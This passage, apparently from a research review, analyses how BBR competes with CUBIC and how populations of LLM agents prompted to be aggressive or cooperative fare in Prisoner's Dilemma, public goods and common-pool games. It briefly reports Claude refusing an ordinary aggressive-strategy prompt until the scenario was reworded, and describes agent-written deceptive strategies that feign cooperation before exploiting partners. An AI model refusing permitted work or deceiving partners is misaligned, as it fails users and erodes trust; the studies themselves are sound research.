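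When BBR shares a link with CUBIC, it updates its estimate of the round-trip time only about every ten seconds. If CUBIC has a large window at that moment, BBR's estimate includes the delay from CUBIC's queue as well as the delay of the path. In one run, the estimate was about 34 per cent too high. BBR then sends aggressively for the next ten seconds, causing losses that shrink CUBIC's window. The queue is short at the next measurement, so BBR lowers its estimate and CUBIC's window can grow again. This cycle may continue indefinitely.

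In the experiments, the swings appeared when one to five of the ten flows used BBR, and BBR's share was also most excessive in those mixes. Scherrer and colleagues proved that, with one flow of each kind, the rates cannot settle under a certain condition. High capacity, long delays and large buffers each make that condition more likely to hold.

An equilibrium between algorithms can exist even when sending rates oscillate. An operator choosing an algorithm for long downloads cares about average throughput over minutes, and the averages can balance even if the rates never do. For someone loading a web page in two seconds, throughput depends on the point in the cycle when the page loads. Averages also hide some of the unfairness, since BBR's peak share is much higher than its mean share.

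It is less certain where the equilibrium lies. Scherrer and colleagues report that BBR flows consistently took more than their share at 1.5 BDP. If that remained true with only one CUBIC flow left, all flows would use BBR at equilibrium, whereas the model's synchronised case predicts about 75 per cent BBR.

Sarpkaya and colleagues tested a similar situation by running BBR flows against a single CUBIC flow. The original BBR took more than its fair share when buffers were small and less when they were large. This supports the pattern Mishra, Tiu and Leong predicted, in which BBR takes over where buffers are small and coexists with CUBIC where they are large. With large buffers, a lone CUBIC flow does better than average, so its operator has no reason to switch.

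Newer versions of BBR take different shares of capacity. BBRv2 got less than its fair share against a single CUBIC flow in both small and large buffers. BBRv3, which Google released in 2023, searches for capacity more persistently. In tests by Sarpkaya and colleagues, it took about its fair share in small buffers and less in large ones. Scherrer and colleagues found that BBRv3 took more than its share in their setting, but without the oscillations.

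Different round-trip times may account for part of the disagreement. Sarpkaya and colleagues point to another study in which BBRv3 dominated CUBIC on a path with a 100-millisecond round-trip time and a 1 BDP buffer. CUBIC recovers slowly from losses on such a path, but it recovered quickly on the 30-millisecond path they tested. The 2022 model therefore explains why a mix can arise, but not how large BBR's share would be today.

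### Does competition between algorithms decide who gets what?

Some network researchers suspect that flows rarely compete in the way these experiments assume. A video stream that needs 5 Mbps won't use 50, even if its algorithm allows it. An internet provider may limit each customer's speed, or use fair queueing to stop one flow from taking another's share. In these cases, switching from CUBIC to BBR has little effect on anyone else, and the payoffs assumed in the model no longer apply.

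Competition can matter a great deal when it occurs. *Prudentia* (Philip, Athapathu and colleagues, 2024) tested live internet services against one another on a shared link. One popular file distribution service left competing applications with as little as 16 per cent of their fair share in a moderately constrained setting. A fair share here is an equal portion, adjusted when some applications need less and leave the rest to others. The tests did not measure how often ordinary users meet this situation. They also compared whole services, which may open several connections at once, so the results do not isolate the effect of the algorithm.

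In the latest census, *Keeping an Eye on Congestion Control in the Wild with Nebby*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2024) found that BBR's share of 20,000 popular websites had shrunk since 2019. About 8 per cent of the sites responded over QUIC, a newer alternative to TCP, and among those CUBIC and BBR were about equally common. Another 6 per cent of the sites, including Apple and Hulu, used a family of algorithms that nobody had publicly documented.

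These figures fit the 2022 forecast better than the earlier prediction that BBR would replace CUBIC, but they are weak evidence that the internet has reached an equilibrium. A count of websites gives a small shop the same weight as a video platform, so BBR's share of traffic could have grown while its share of sites fell. *Keeping an Eye on Congestion Control in the Wild with Nebby* took measurements from cloud servers in Ohio, Paris, Mumbai, Singapore and São Paulo, and found that the choice of algorithm also varied by region. CUBIC is the default in Linux, and many operators may never have compared it with anything else.

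Large operators have also chosen different algorithms. *CCAnalyzer* (2024) reports that Akamai, which delivers content for many other companies, had largely replaced its own algorithm with BBR. Facebook had earlier deployed Copa, but its main website used CUBIC. Such companies have different users and priorities, so a mix of algorithms can arise even if no single link is at the balance point that the model describes.

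### When the algorithm learns

CUBIC and BBR follow rules that engineers wrote in advance, whereas a learned congestion controller adjusts its behaviour to improve a score. PCC Vivace does this while it runs, by trying slightly higher and lower sending rates and moving towards whichever scores better. Its score rises with throughput and falls with lost packets and growing delay. Other learned controllers train in simulated networks before deployment.

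In CUBIC, the convention is a rule for how far to cut back after a loss, and the nearest equivalent in a learned controller is the weight that its score gives to losses and delay. If that weight is small, the controller can learn to keep sending while others slow down. PCC Vivace's advantage over CUBIC in the ten-flow test shows that penalties for loss and delay do not by themselves ensure a fair division of bandwidth.

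An operator can also adjust such weights in small steps. The choice is then more like the game of Akella and colleagues, in which each sender sets its own degree of aggression, than a choice between two finished products. A balance between CUBIC and one version of a controller could break down as soon as someone released a slightly more aggressive version. Whether escalation led to collapse would depend on how much the extra losses hurt the more aggressive sender. This is an inference from the older models, since the ten-flow test did not let operators change the weights.

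A controller trained only among CUBIC flows can learn to exploit the way they cut back their sending rates. It would face very different conditions once most of its neighbours used the same controller. Developers could test for this by training and evaluating it in several mixes, including one made up entirely of copies of itself.

### The choice belongs to operators

Website operators, not the flows themselves, choose the algorithm that servers use to send data, usually without visitors' knowledge. Dropbox, YouTube and Spotify cited better throughput when they adopted BBR. In the 2021 paper, Mishra and colleagues assume that operators can discover the gain through A/B tests, in which some traffic uses the new algorithm and the rest keeps the old one.

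Such a test can be very misleading for a large operator. Suppose two companies each own five of the ten flows in the earlier example, and every flow starts on CUBIC at 10 Mbps. One company switches a single flow to BBR and sees it reach 62.6 Mbps while its other flows drop to 4.2 Mbps, so BBR appears to be 15 times as fast. If the company then switches all five, each gets 12.5 Mbps, only 25 per cent more than before the test. If the other company switches too, every flow is back at 10 Mbps. A developer who tests a more aggressive AI agent on a few users of a shared service could overestimate the benefit of a full rollout in the same way.

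Operators can also consider factors that the throughput game leaves out. After researchers documented how BBR treated CUBIC flows, Google made BBRv2 respond to packet loss, even though this gave up some of BBR's advantage. It then made BBRv3 more aggressive because BBRv2 had been too slow to use available capacity. One company was thus able to make much of the internet's traffic more or less aggressive with a software update.

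## Do aggressive LLM agents displace cooperative ones when they meet in pairs?

Someone deploying an LLM agent can tell it to be aggressive or cooperative and leave the strategy to the model, whereas a website operator chooses between finished algorithms such as CUBIC and BBR. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, examined which of these attitudes would prevail if users tended to copy the agents that earned most. Their agents met in pairs and kept the same partner for 1,000 rounds, so each could respond to what the other had done.

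Every round was a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents that cooperated got 3 points each, and two that defected got 1 each. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. Cooperating was the restrained action and defecting was the aggressive one.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the strategies in ordinary language, and GPT-4o turned them into Python code. For each prompt, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. The Default prompt explained the game and specified which attitude the strategy should have. The Refine prompt also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy. The Prose prompt described a situation such as a trade negotiation, without any game theory, and the model then adapted its plan to the game. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for an early Prose scenario about academics who could share or hide their findings.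 Moving the scenario to commercial engineering solved the problem.

With the Default prompt, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies cooperated in nearly every round against each other, but in only 37 per cent of rounds against aggressive strategies. The aggressive strategies cooperated in 26 to 30 per cent of rounds, regardless of the opposing strategy. Neutral strategies behaved almost exactly like cooperative ones, so there were effectively only two types.

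### What the payoffs imply

The table shows the average points per round for GPT-4o's strategies with the Default prompt.

| Opponent | Aggressive agent earns | Cooperative agent earns | Neutral agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Cooperative | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Neutral | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

An aggressive agent scores 2.09 points to a cooperative partner's 1.55, but it would have earned 3 by cooperating. It can outscore every partner it meets and still earn fewer points in total than cooperative agents do.

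If a share *x* of a large population is aggressive and the rest are cooperative, aggressive agents average 2.09 − 0.28*x* points per round and cooperative ones 3.00 − 1.45*x*. The two averages are equal when *x* is about 78 per cent. As in the Stag Hunt, this is a tipping point, above which aggressive agents score higher and displace the cooperative ones. The population then ends up all aggressive and averages 1.81 points per agent per round, 40 per cent less than if all its members were cooperative.

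With the other two prompts, GPT-4o's aggressive agents did worse than its cooperative ones against every type of opponent, so there was no tipping share. Claude's Default strategies had a tipping share of about 91 per cent.

### Why replying in kind protects cooperators

Most of the cooperative strategies resembled Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. An agent that always defects against Tit for Tat gets 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each of the other 999, an average of 1.004 per round. Two Tit for Tat players average 3 each. The first aggressor in a population of such players therefore earns about a third of what the others do, whereas in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma it would always earn more than them.

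Retaliation deters defection only if the partners are likely to meet again. By the same reasoning as for colluding sellers, an agent here gains nothing overall by defecting on a partner that never forgives if the chance of another round is always at least one half. *CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark of cooperation among LLM agents, found that recent models consistently defected when they met only once.

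Retaliation in a pair also affects only the aggressor. A Tit for Tat player can stop cooperating with one aggressor and keep cooperating with its other partners. An assistant on a shared API can't retaliate this selectively, because if it responds to a heavy user by sending more requests, it slows the service for restrained users too.

The strategies of Willis and colleagues were fixed programs, but LLM agents that choose each move as they play can also retaliate. In one test in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents chose quantities, and each earned more if the other held back. Their combined earnings would be highest at 3.75 each, but the Nash equilibrium is 5 each. The LLM agent chose 5 when the researchers raised its opponent's quantity to 5.625, and went back to 3.75 when they cut the opponent's quantity to 2.5. It also held back less as the end of the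 game approached, as theory predicts when there are few future earnings left to protect.

Other models were less consistent. In *CoopEval*, changing the probability of another round made little difference to how much they cooperated, and they cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. A model that can write a good reciprocal strategy may therefore not reciprocate reliably in live play.

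### From payoffs to takeovers

To see where a population would end up, Willis and colleagues used a Moran process, a model that comes from genetics. It starts with twelve agents and repeats the following steps:

1. Every agent plays a match against each of the others, drawing a fresh strategy of its own attitude for each match.
2. The process picks one agent to copy. An agent's chance of being picked is proportional to its total payoff.
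3. The copy replaces an agent picked at random.

The process stops when all twelve agents have the same attitude, and chance strongly affects which attitude that is. With four agents of each attitude and the GPT-4o payoffs above, an aggressive agent earns about 16 per cent less than the others, but the next copy is still aggressive 29.6 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent if payoffs had no effect.

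If payoffs made no difference, each attitude would take over in a percentage of runs equal to its starting share of the agents. Aggression would take over in 33 per cent of runs from an equal start, and in 67 per cent from a start with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents. The table shows how often aggression actually took over in 100 runs of each setting. "Errors" means that each action had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed.

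| Model and prompt | Equal start | Equal start, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Default | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, Refine | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| GPT-4o, Prose | 13% | 23% | 35% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Refine | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Prose | 14% | 17% | 41% | 61% |

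GPT-4o's 66 per cent with the Default prompt is almost exactly the chance level, even though eight aggressors out of twelve is well below the 78 per cent tipping share. The main reason, as in the Hawk-Dove game with ten agents, is that an aggressor never meets itself. In a group this small, the tipping point is eight aggressors, where all three attitudes earn about 21.4 points over their eleven matches, so payoffs favour none of them.

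The results also fit the average payoffs fairly well. Based on those payoffs, aggression should take over in about 21 per cent of runs from an equal start and 61 per cent from an aggressive majority. In the simulations it took over in 14 and 66 per cent, and with only 100 runs these differences could be chance.

If payoffs don't matter, a lone newcomer in a population of twelve has a one in twelve chance of taking over, or about 8.3 per cent. *The Role of Opportunistic Punishment in the Evolution of Cooperation* (2010) uses this kind of benchmark to judge whether selection favours a strategy. On GPT-4o's Default payoffs, a single aggressor among eleven restrained agents would take over about 3.4 per cent of the time. A single restrained agent among eleven aggressors would take over about 8 per cent of the time, nearly the chance level, even though it starts with the lowest payoff in the group.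 If restrained agents pass the tipping point by chance, they gain enough from meeting each other that selection then favours them. Universal aggression is therefore evolutionarily stable here, but in a population of twelve that barely reduces a restrained newcomer's chance of taking over.

### What newer models did

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 500 runs per setting. His later paper, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), reports the same tests on models from four Chinese laboratories. Both papers are single-author preprints. The table shows how often aggression took over when aggressive agents started in the majority, with the lowest and highest figures across the three prompts.

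| Model | Without errors | With errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12–59% | 60–64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24–65% | 61–77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36–62% | 63–70% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22–46% | 52–66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37–48% | 72–75% |
| Qwen3-Max | 19–43% | 58–77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17–57% | 55–63% |
| GLM-5.1 | 45–70% | 66–80% |

Zúñiga Bolívar describes all four Western models as resisting takeover when there were no errors, because every result was below the 67 per cent expected by chance. The resistance was modest, since in five of the twelve combinations of model and prompt the population still became entirely aggressive in 56 to 65 per cent of runs. With errors, the range was 52 to 77 per cent. Three combinations were then above the chance level, although Zúñiga Bolívar counts only two in the text, omitting Gemini 3.1 Pro's 70 per cent with the Prose prompt.

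From an equal start without errors, aggression won in between 1 and 27 per cent of runs, depending on the model and prompt. The average across the eight models was about 13 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for GPT-4o. With errors, aggression won more often with the newer models, in an average of 32 per cent of runs compared with 22 per cent for GPT-4o. Willis and his co-authors found in their 2026 group experiments that newer models made outcomes worse.

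In the first of his two studies, each company's own model turned its strategies into code, so a difference between companies could reflect coding ability as well as attitude. *Not a Monolith* removed this problem by using GPT-5.4 Mini to write all the code. With the Default prompt and an equal start, aggressive agents won in 1 per cent of runs with Qwen3-Max, 2 per cent with Kimi K2.5, 8 per cent with GLM-5.1 and 9 per cent with DeepSeek V4 Pro. When a second model rewrote the code for a tenth of the strategies, none of these figures changed by more than 4 percentage points. The Chinese and Western models both averaged 5 per cent, so the differences were between laboratories rather than countries.

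The prompt seems to affect how cooperative a model's agents are at least as much as the laboratory that made the model, which Zúñiga Bolívar concludes is the determining factor. Aggressive majorities took over in 17 per cent of Kimi's runs with the Default prompt and 57 per cent with Prose. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure rose from 12 per cent with Default to 59 per cent with Refine. The ranking of laboratories also changed when there were errors. With the Default prompt, Qwen3-Max had one of the lowest takeover rates without errors, at 19 per cent, and one of the highest with them, at 77 per cent.

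Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast between companies' models in tournaments where the models chose each move during play. Gemini retaliated readily and exploited partners that cooperated too much, while OpenAI's models were more forgiving. This agreement is useful because the two studies used very different methods.

An aggressive takeover also does much more harm with some models than with others. Agents are called "aggressive" here because their prompt asked for aggression, however they behave. With the Default prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive agents never cooperated with each other and averaged 1 point per round. After refining their strategies, they averaged 2.43, not far below the 3 points of full cooperation. Willis and colleagues rightly warn that refinement makes aggression more viable, but it does so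 largely by making aggressive agents cooperate more, so the takeovers it makes more likely are also less harmful.

### Do errors favour aggression?

Errors raised the share of aggressive takeovers in nearly every setting. Willis and colleagues suggest that this is because errors hide aggression. When agents can defect by accident, an agent whose partner suddenly defects can no longer be sure that the partner is trying to exploit it, so it has less reason to retaliate.

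The payoffs suggest a simpler explanation, which is that cooperative agents usually had a smaller lead in matches with errors. Aggressive agents still never earned more than cooperative ones against the same type of opponent, with either model and any prompt. With GPT-4o's Refine prompt, cooperative agents in a mixed group earned about 13 per cent more than aggressive ones without errors, and about 6 per cent more with errors. The next table compares the simulation results with what a constant lead of each size would produce in a Moran process with twelve agents.

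| Lead of restrained agents | Equal start: predicted | Equal start: simulated | Aggressive majority: predicted | Aggressive majority: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (no errors) | 19% | 19% | 50% | 49% |
| 6% (errors) | 26% | 28% | 59% | 63% |
| None | 33% | – | 67% | – |

For GPT-4o, errors narrowed the gap between the payoffs for cooperation and aggression but did not make aggression the better choice. The outcome therefore depended more on chance and on the starting shares of aggressive and cooperative agents. A population that starts with an aggressive majority will then usually become entirely aggressive, even though each agent would earn slightly more by cooperating.

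This can't explain all the newer results. If errors only evened out the payoffs, aggression would win at most a third of runs from an equal start. In five of the 24 combinations that Zúñiga Bolívar tested, it won between 40 and 44 per cent, too many to be due to chance with 500 runs each. The most striking case was Qwen3-Max with the Default prompt, where aggression won 1 per cent of runs without errors and 44 per cent with them.

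One possible cause is forgiveness. The models wrote a separate set of strategies for the game with errors, where it makes sense to overlook a few defections because some are accidents. The table gives the tipping share in a large population where aggressive agents always try to defect and restrained agents play either strict Tit for Tat or a version that overlooks a third of defections.

| Restrained strategy | No errors | 10% errors |
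|---|---|---|
| Strict Tit for Tat | over 99.9% | 88% |
| Overlooks a third of defections | 67% | 36% |

With errors, two strict Tit for Tat players average only 2.25 points, because each error starts a cycle of retaliation that lasts until another error ends it. Forgiveness raises their average to 2.74, but it also raises what a constant defector earns against them from 1.60 to 2.54. With so much less protection, even a population that starts with equal shares of each type, one third of them aggressors, is close to the tipping point. We can only guess whether this happened to Qwen3-Max, because Zúñiga Bolívar gives payoffs only for matches without errors.

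### Could a stable mix have appeared?

The Moran process in these studies could not end with a stable mix of aggressive and cooperative agents, because it stops only when one attitude is left. Even if the agents had played the Hawk-Dove game, the results would still have been percentages of aggressive and cooperative takeovers.

According to *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008), a finite population in such a game typically fluctuates around the stable mix until chance eliminates one of the strategies. The time this takes grows exponentially with population size, so a mix that soon disappears among twelve agents could last practically forever among thousands. *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) found that both strategies can survive indefinitely if the population grows quickly enough, as the number of deployed agents might.

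Unlike the simulations, the pairwise payoffs can reveal a stable mix, because they show whether aggressive or cooperative agents earn more when aggressors are rare and when they are common. The three papers give payoffs without errors for 30 combinations of model and prompt. Comparing aggressive with cooperative agents in each combination gives the following results.

| Outcome in a large population | Combinations out of 30 |
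|---|---|
| Aggression dies out from any starting share | 21 |
| Aggression takes over only above a tipping share | 9 |
| Stable mix | 0 |
| Aggression takes over from any starting share | 0 |

The nine tipping shares range from about 71 per cent, for GLM-5.1 with the Prose prompt, to almost 100 per cent. Aggressive agents came closest to matching cooperative ones with Claude Sonnet 4.6's Refine prompt, where they earned 2.82 against cooperative agents, who earned 3.00 against each other. So without errors, the lack of lasting mixes results from the strategies themselves, not just from the simulation.

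When errors are included, the question is open for the newer models. Aggression must have had some advantage in the five combinations where it won at least 40 per cent of runs from an equal start. Payoffs that produce a stable mix of aggressive and cooperative agents are one possible explanation.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents, all running on the model Kimi-K2, write programs that could read the opponent's code before choosing a move. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some to use deception where it helped, and some only to maximise their payoff. They then put the average payoffs into the replicator equation, which allows several types to coexist and so could have shown a mix directly.

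The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma had two stable outcomes, one with only cooperative agents and one with only deceptive agents, so the result again depended on the starting shares. In the second game, agents collected coins on a grid, and taking a coin of the other player's colour made that player lose 2 points. The agents that only maximised their own payoff took over from every starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because Tit for Tat is easy to write as a program, whereas a fair way of sharing coins on a grid is not. Reciprocity may be just as hard to program for agents on a real shared service.

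### When strategies improve

Each attitude in the Moran experiments kept the same 25 strategies throughout, so selection could change the number of aggressive agents but not their strategies. Users would probably drop strategies that failed and refine those that worked. *Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators* describes a system in which language models use tournament results to rewrite their programs. The system produced cooperative strategies that outperformed standard reciprocal ones, as well as deceptive strategies that first appeared cooperative, then drew the opponent in and finally exploited it.

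Strategies that people wrote or trained for the same game show how much room there is for improvement. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) ran Moran processes for every pair of 164 strategies and found that those with long memories and sophisticated behaviour outperformed many others. Tit for Tat did not win a further contest with more than 250 strategies, described in *A new preprint* (2025), a blog post about a rerun of Robert Axelrod's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament. The tipping shares above apply to strategies that the models wrote without having seen how earlier ones fared, and a few rounds of competition could raise or lower those shares.

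## What happens in large groups of anonymous agents?

Retaliation can protect cooperation between two agents, but in a group that shares one resource it hurts restrained agents as well as aggressors. In *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games*, Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues (2019) say this is why cooperation among three or more people tends to decline over time. Anonymity makes this worse, because an agent that sees only how many others cooperated does not know whom to retaliate against.

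### Why replying in kind fails in a group

Suppose four agents play a public goods game with the same payoffs as the gradual slowdown in the API example. Contributing corresponds to holding back, and free-riding to heavy use. If all four contribute for 20 rounds, each earns 40. Now suppose one agent always free-rides, while the other three contribute in the first round and continue only if everyone else contributed in the previous round. The free-rider earns 2.5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 21.5, so it would have earned more by contributing. But the other three earn 20.5 each, slightly less than the agent they are punishing.

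Under a more lenient rule, agents keep contributing as long as at least two of the other three contributed. A lone free-rider then earns 2.5 in every round, or 50 in total, while the others earn 30 each, so agents have an incentive to be the one who free-rides.

Strict rules also become unworkable as groups grow, because each round is more likely to include an accident. If each agent accidentally fails to contribute 1 per cent of the time, everyone contributes in 96 per cent of rounds in a group of four, 53 per cent in a group of 64 and 8 per cent in a group of 256.

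Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, found a strategy that copes better with mistakes. An All-or-None player contributes only after a round in which everyone contributed or everyone free-rode. After one mistake, the whole group free-rides for a round and then resumes contributing. In populations of 100 agents playing in groups of two to ten, this strategy or a close variant was the most common. It spreads among agents that always free-ride only once enough agents use it.

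All-or-None is much weaker in a large group with the payoffs above. A constant free-rider among three All-or-None players alternates between payoffs of 2.5 and 1, averaging 1.75, compared with 2 for contributing. Among 63 of them it averages 1.98, only 0.02 less than it would get by contributing. Even without free-riders, 64 All-or-None players with a 1 per cent error rate would contribute only about half the time. Pinheiro and colleagues compared group sizes using more generous payoffs, which returned 85 per cent of each contribution to the agent that made it.

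Once a group is large, making it larger does not by itself seem to change how people behave. Pereda and colleagues ran a public goods game for two weeks with groups of 100 and 1,000 people. In both, each point contributed was worth ten to the group. Average contributions were indistinguishable, starting at a little under half of what people had, rising slightly for a few rounds and then slowly declining. The information people saw had a larger effect. When they saw how many people had contributed each amount, but not the average, most ended up giving either everything or nothing.

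People can also reciprocate within a large group if they have a separate way to respond to individual members. In *Think global, act local*, Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues (2016) added a Prisoner's Dilemma between neighbours to a public goods game with about 39 players. People cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little to the group, and these low contributors gave more if both of their neighbours defected. Anonymous assistants on an API can't reciprocate this way because they have no such neighbours.

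### Where a mix can be stable

Willis and colleagues used three group games in their 2026 paper on hundreds of agents. We first work out what would happen if every agent always took the same action, then look at what the language models did.

The public goods game has no stable mix of contributors and free-riders. In a group of *n*, a contributor gets back 2/*n* of each unit it contributes. It breaks even in a group of two, but in any larger group an agent does better by free-riding. Free-riding gains it half a unit per round in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64.

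The threshold game requires half the group to contribute. As in the API example, the group is at a Nash equilibrium when exactly half contribute, but agents that copy whoever earns more will move away from it.

The threshold game is harder when agents from a large population form new groups at random each time. The calculation for four randomising assistants applies again, so an agent in a group of four never gains by contributing. In groups of 64, one contribution has at most a 10 per cent chance of deciding the outcome. For an agent to gain by contributing, reaching the threshold would have to be worth about 10 times what the agent gives up, instead of twice.

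The common-pool game represents a resource that grows back, such as a forest. In each round, a group of *n* agents shares a stock *S*. A restrained agent takes *S*/(2*n*) and a heavy user takes twice as much. The remaining stock, a fraction *y* of capacity, then regrows to 3*y* − 2*y*² of capacity. If the stock starts full and everyone is restrained, half remains and regrows to full capacity.

If a constant share *c* of agents is restrained, the stock settles at (3*c* − 2)/*c*² of capacity. The table shows what each agent then earns per round, scaled so that each earns 2 when all are restrained.

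| Restrained share | Stock | Restrained agent | Heavy user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2.00 | – | 2.00 |
| 90% | 86% | 1.73 | 3.46 | 1.90 |
| 80% | 63% | 1.25 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 70% | 20% | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 67% or less | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Heavy users always earn twice as much as restrained agents in the same group. Agents that compared themselves only with others in their group would therefore keep switching to heavy use until the stock collapsed.

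Small groups can still support a stable mix of heavy and restrained users if agents compare themselves with the whole population. In a group of four that plays for 20 rounds from a full stock, a lone heavy user earns about 46 units, compared with 40 if all four are restrained. If a second agent becomes a heavy user, both earn only about 12.5, whereas the second would have earned 23 by staying restrained. In a large population that forms random groups of four, the two strategies therefore earn the same when about 16 per cent of agents are heavy users. Each agent then averages about 32 units, a fifth less than if all were restrained. This mix is stable against small changes, but heavy use takes over if more than about 86 per cent of agents become heavy users.

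In a group of 64, one heavy user barely affects the stock and earns about 79 units instead of 40. An agent earns more from heavy use whatever the others do, but once everyone does it, the stock is gone after one round and each agent has earned only 4. The same rules that can produce a stable mix in small groups can therefore cause complete collapse in large ones.

### What the models' strategies did

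Willis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies that could respond to earlier rounds. Each model wrote 512 collective and 512 selfish strategies for each of three games, or 9,216 in all. The prompts used four synonyms for each attitude, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for collective. Every game lasted 20 rounds, and agents saw only how many others had cooperated.

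The researchers first tested each strategy against every possible history of a shorter game with four players and seven rounds. The table shows the strategies' average cooperation rates, with the collective figure before the selfish one.

| Model | Public goods | Threshold | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% / 8% | 79% / 19% | 51% / 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% / 14% | 70% / 22% | 33% / 12% |
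| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% / 9% | 91% / 24% | 67% / 15% |

They then mixed each model's collective and selfish strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, with 200 trials for each mix. In the public goods game, welfare in Claude and GPT groups collapsed when the share of collective strategies fell to around 40 per cent. Gemini groups did well even when every strategy was selfish, largely because Gemini's selfish strategies were much more likely to contribute in the first round.

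Two GPT strategies, each typical of its set, show how such a collapse happens. The collective one contributes in the first round, and afterwards whenever at least half the group contributed in the previous round. The selfish one free-rides for two rounds, contributes once at least half the others have done so twice in a row, and free-rides again at the end. If fewer than half contribute twice in a row, it never contributes again. A group in which half the agents use the collective strategy can therefore keep contributing, with the selfish agents joining in from the third round. Adding selfish agents makes little difference until they slightly outnumber the collective ones, at which point contributions stop altogether.

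In the threshold game, welfare was highest when about half the agents in a group were collective. To do well, Claude groups needed only about 40 per cent of their agents to be collective, GPT groups 45 per cent and Gemini groups 50 per cent. When the share was larger, more agents contributed than the group needed. Groups with a selfish majority did worse as they grew.

In the common-pool game, Gemini groups of four did well with every mix. But even an all-collective Gemini group of 64 reached only half the possible welfare. Claude and GPT groups did well at every size if all their members were collective. A developer who tested Gemini's strategies only in small groups would have missed this problem.

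### What happened when users copied one another

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude. In each generation, users played at least four games in random groups and then compared results with a random peer. They were more likely to copy a peer who had done better. Small random changes kept every option available. The table shows the average shares at the end of 100 runs of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0 per cent at the lowest possible total payoff and 100 per cent at the highest.

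| Model and attitude | Public goods, groups of 4 | Threshold, 4 | Common pool, 4 | Public goods, groups of 64 | Threshold, 64 | Common pool, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, collective | 13% | 6% | 7% | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Claude, selfish | 24% | 31% | 1% | 8% | 5% | 38% |
| Gemini, collective | 17% | 4% | 43% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| Gemini, selfish | 27% | 13% | 41% | 16% | 6% | 14% |
| GPT, collective | 9% | 9% | 6% | 8% | 7% | 6% |
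| GPT, selfish | 9% | 38% | 2% | 65% | 80% | 29% |
| All collective | 40% | 18% | 56% | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Welfare | 65% | 57% | 91% | 4% | 23% | 15% |

Selfish strategies dominated all three games in groups of 64. In the public goods game, each agent averaged about 1.04 units per round, barely more than the 1 unit it would get if nobody contributed. In the threshold game, welfare was 23 per cent, slightly below the 24 per cent that universal free-riding would produce. In the common-pool game, agents averaged about 10 units over 20 rounds, compared with 40 under constant restraint.

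Both attitudes survived in substantial numbers in groups of four, but some of these mixes may not be stable. Random changes alone would keep about half the users collective even if payoffs had no effect. A mix that payoffs sustain should persist when users respond more strongly to payoffs, so the table shows the collective share when users were four times less and four times more sensitive to differences in success.

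| Game and group size | Weak response | Standard response | Strong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 53% | 40% | 18% |
| Threshold, 4 | 26% | 18% | 24% |
| Common pool, 4 | 61% | 56% | 12% |
| Public goods, 64 | 23% | 11% | 4% |
| Threshold, 64 | 24% | 9% | 3% |
| Common pool, 64 | 36% | 19% | 6% |

The threshold game in groups of four is the best candidate for a stable mix. The share of users with collective strategies stayed near a fifth, and under the strong response 59 per cent of users had selfish GPT strategies and 18 per cent had collective ones. Agents that always took the same action could not sustain this mix, so it presumably depended on how the strategies reacted to earlier rounds.

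The common-pool result shows that a selfish instruction does not always lead to aggressive behaviour. Under the strong response, 87 per cent of users in groups of four had selfish Gemini strategies, yet welfare rose to 94 per cent, almost exactly the level that constant restraint would produce. Those strategies evidently preserved the stock when the group was small enough for their own restraint to matter.

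Willis and colleagues suggest that collective strategies survived in small groups through group selection, in which some groups happen to be entirely collective and do so well that others copy them. Playing more games per generation should weaken this effect, because every user's luck evens out. But raising the number from 4 to 16 left the collective share at 40 per cent in the public goods game and lowered it only from 56 to 54 per cent in the common-pool game. A simpler explanation may be that an aggressive agent gains less in a small group and is more likely to make others stop cooperating.

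### A greedy newcomer in a fishery

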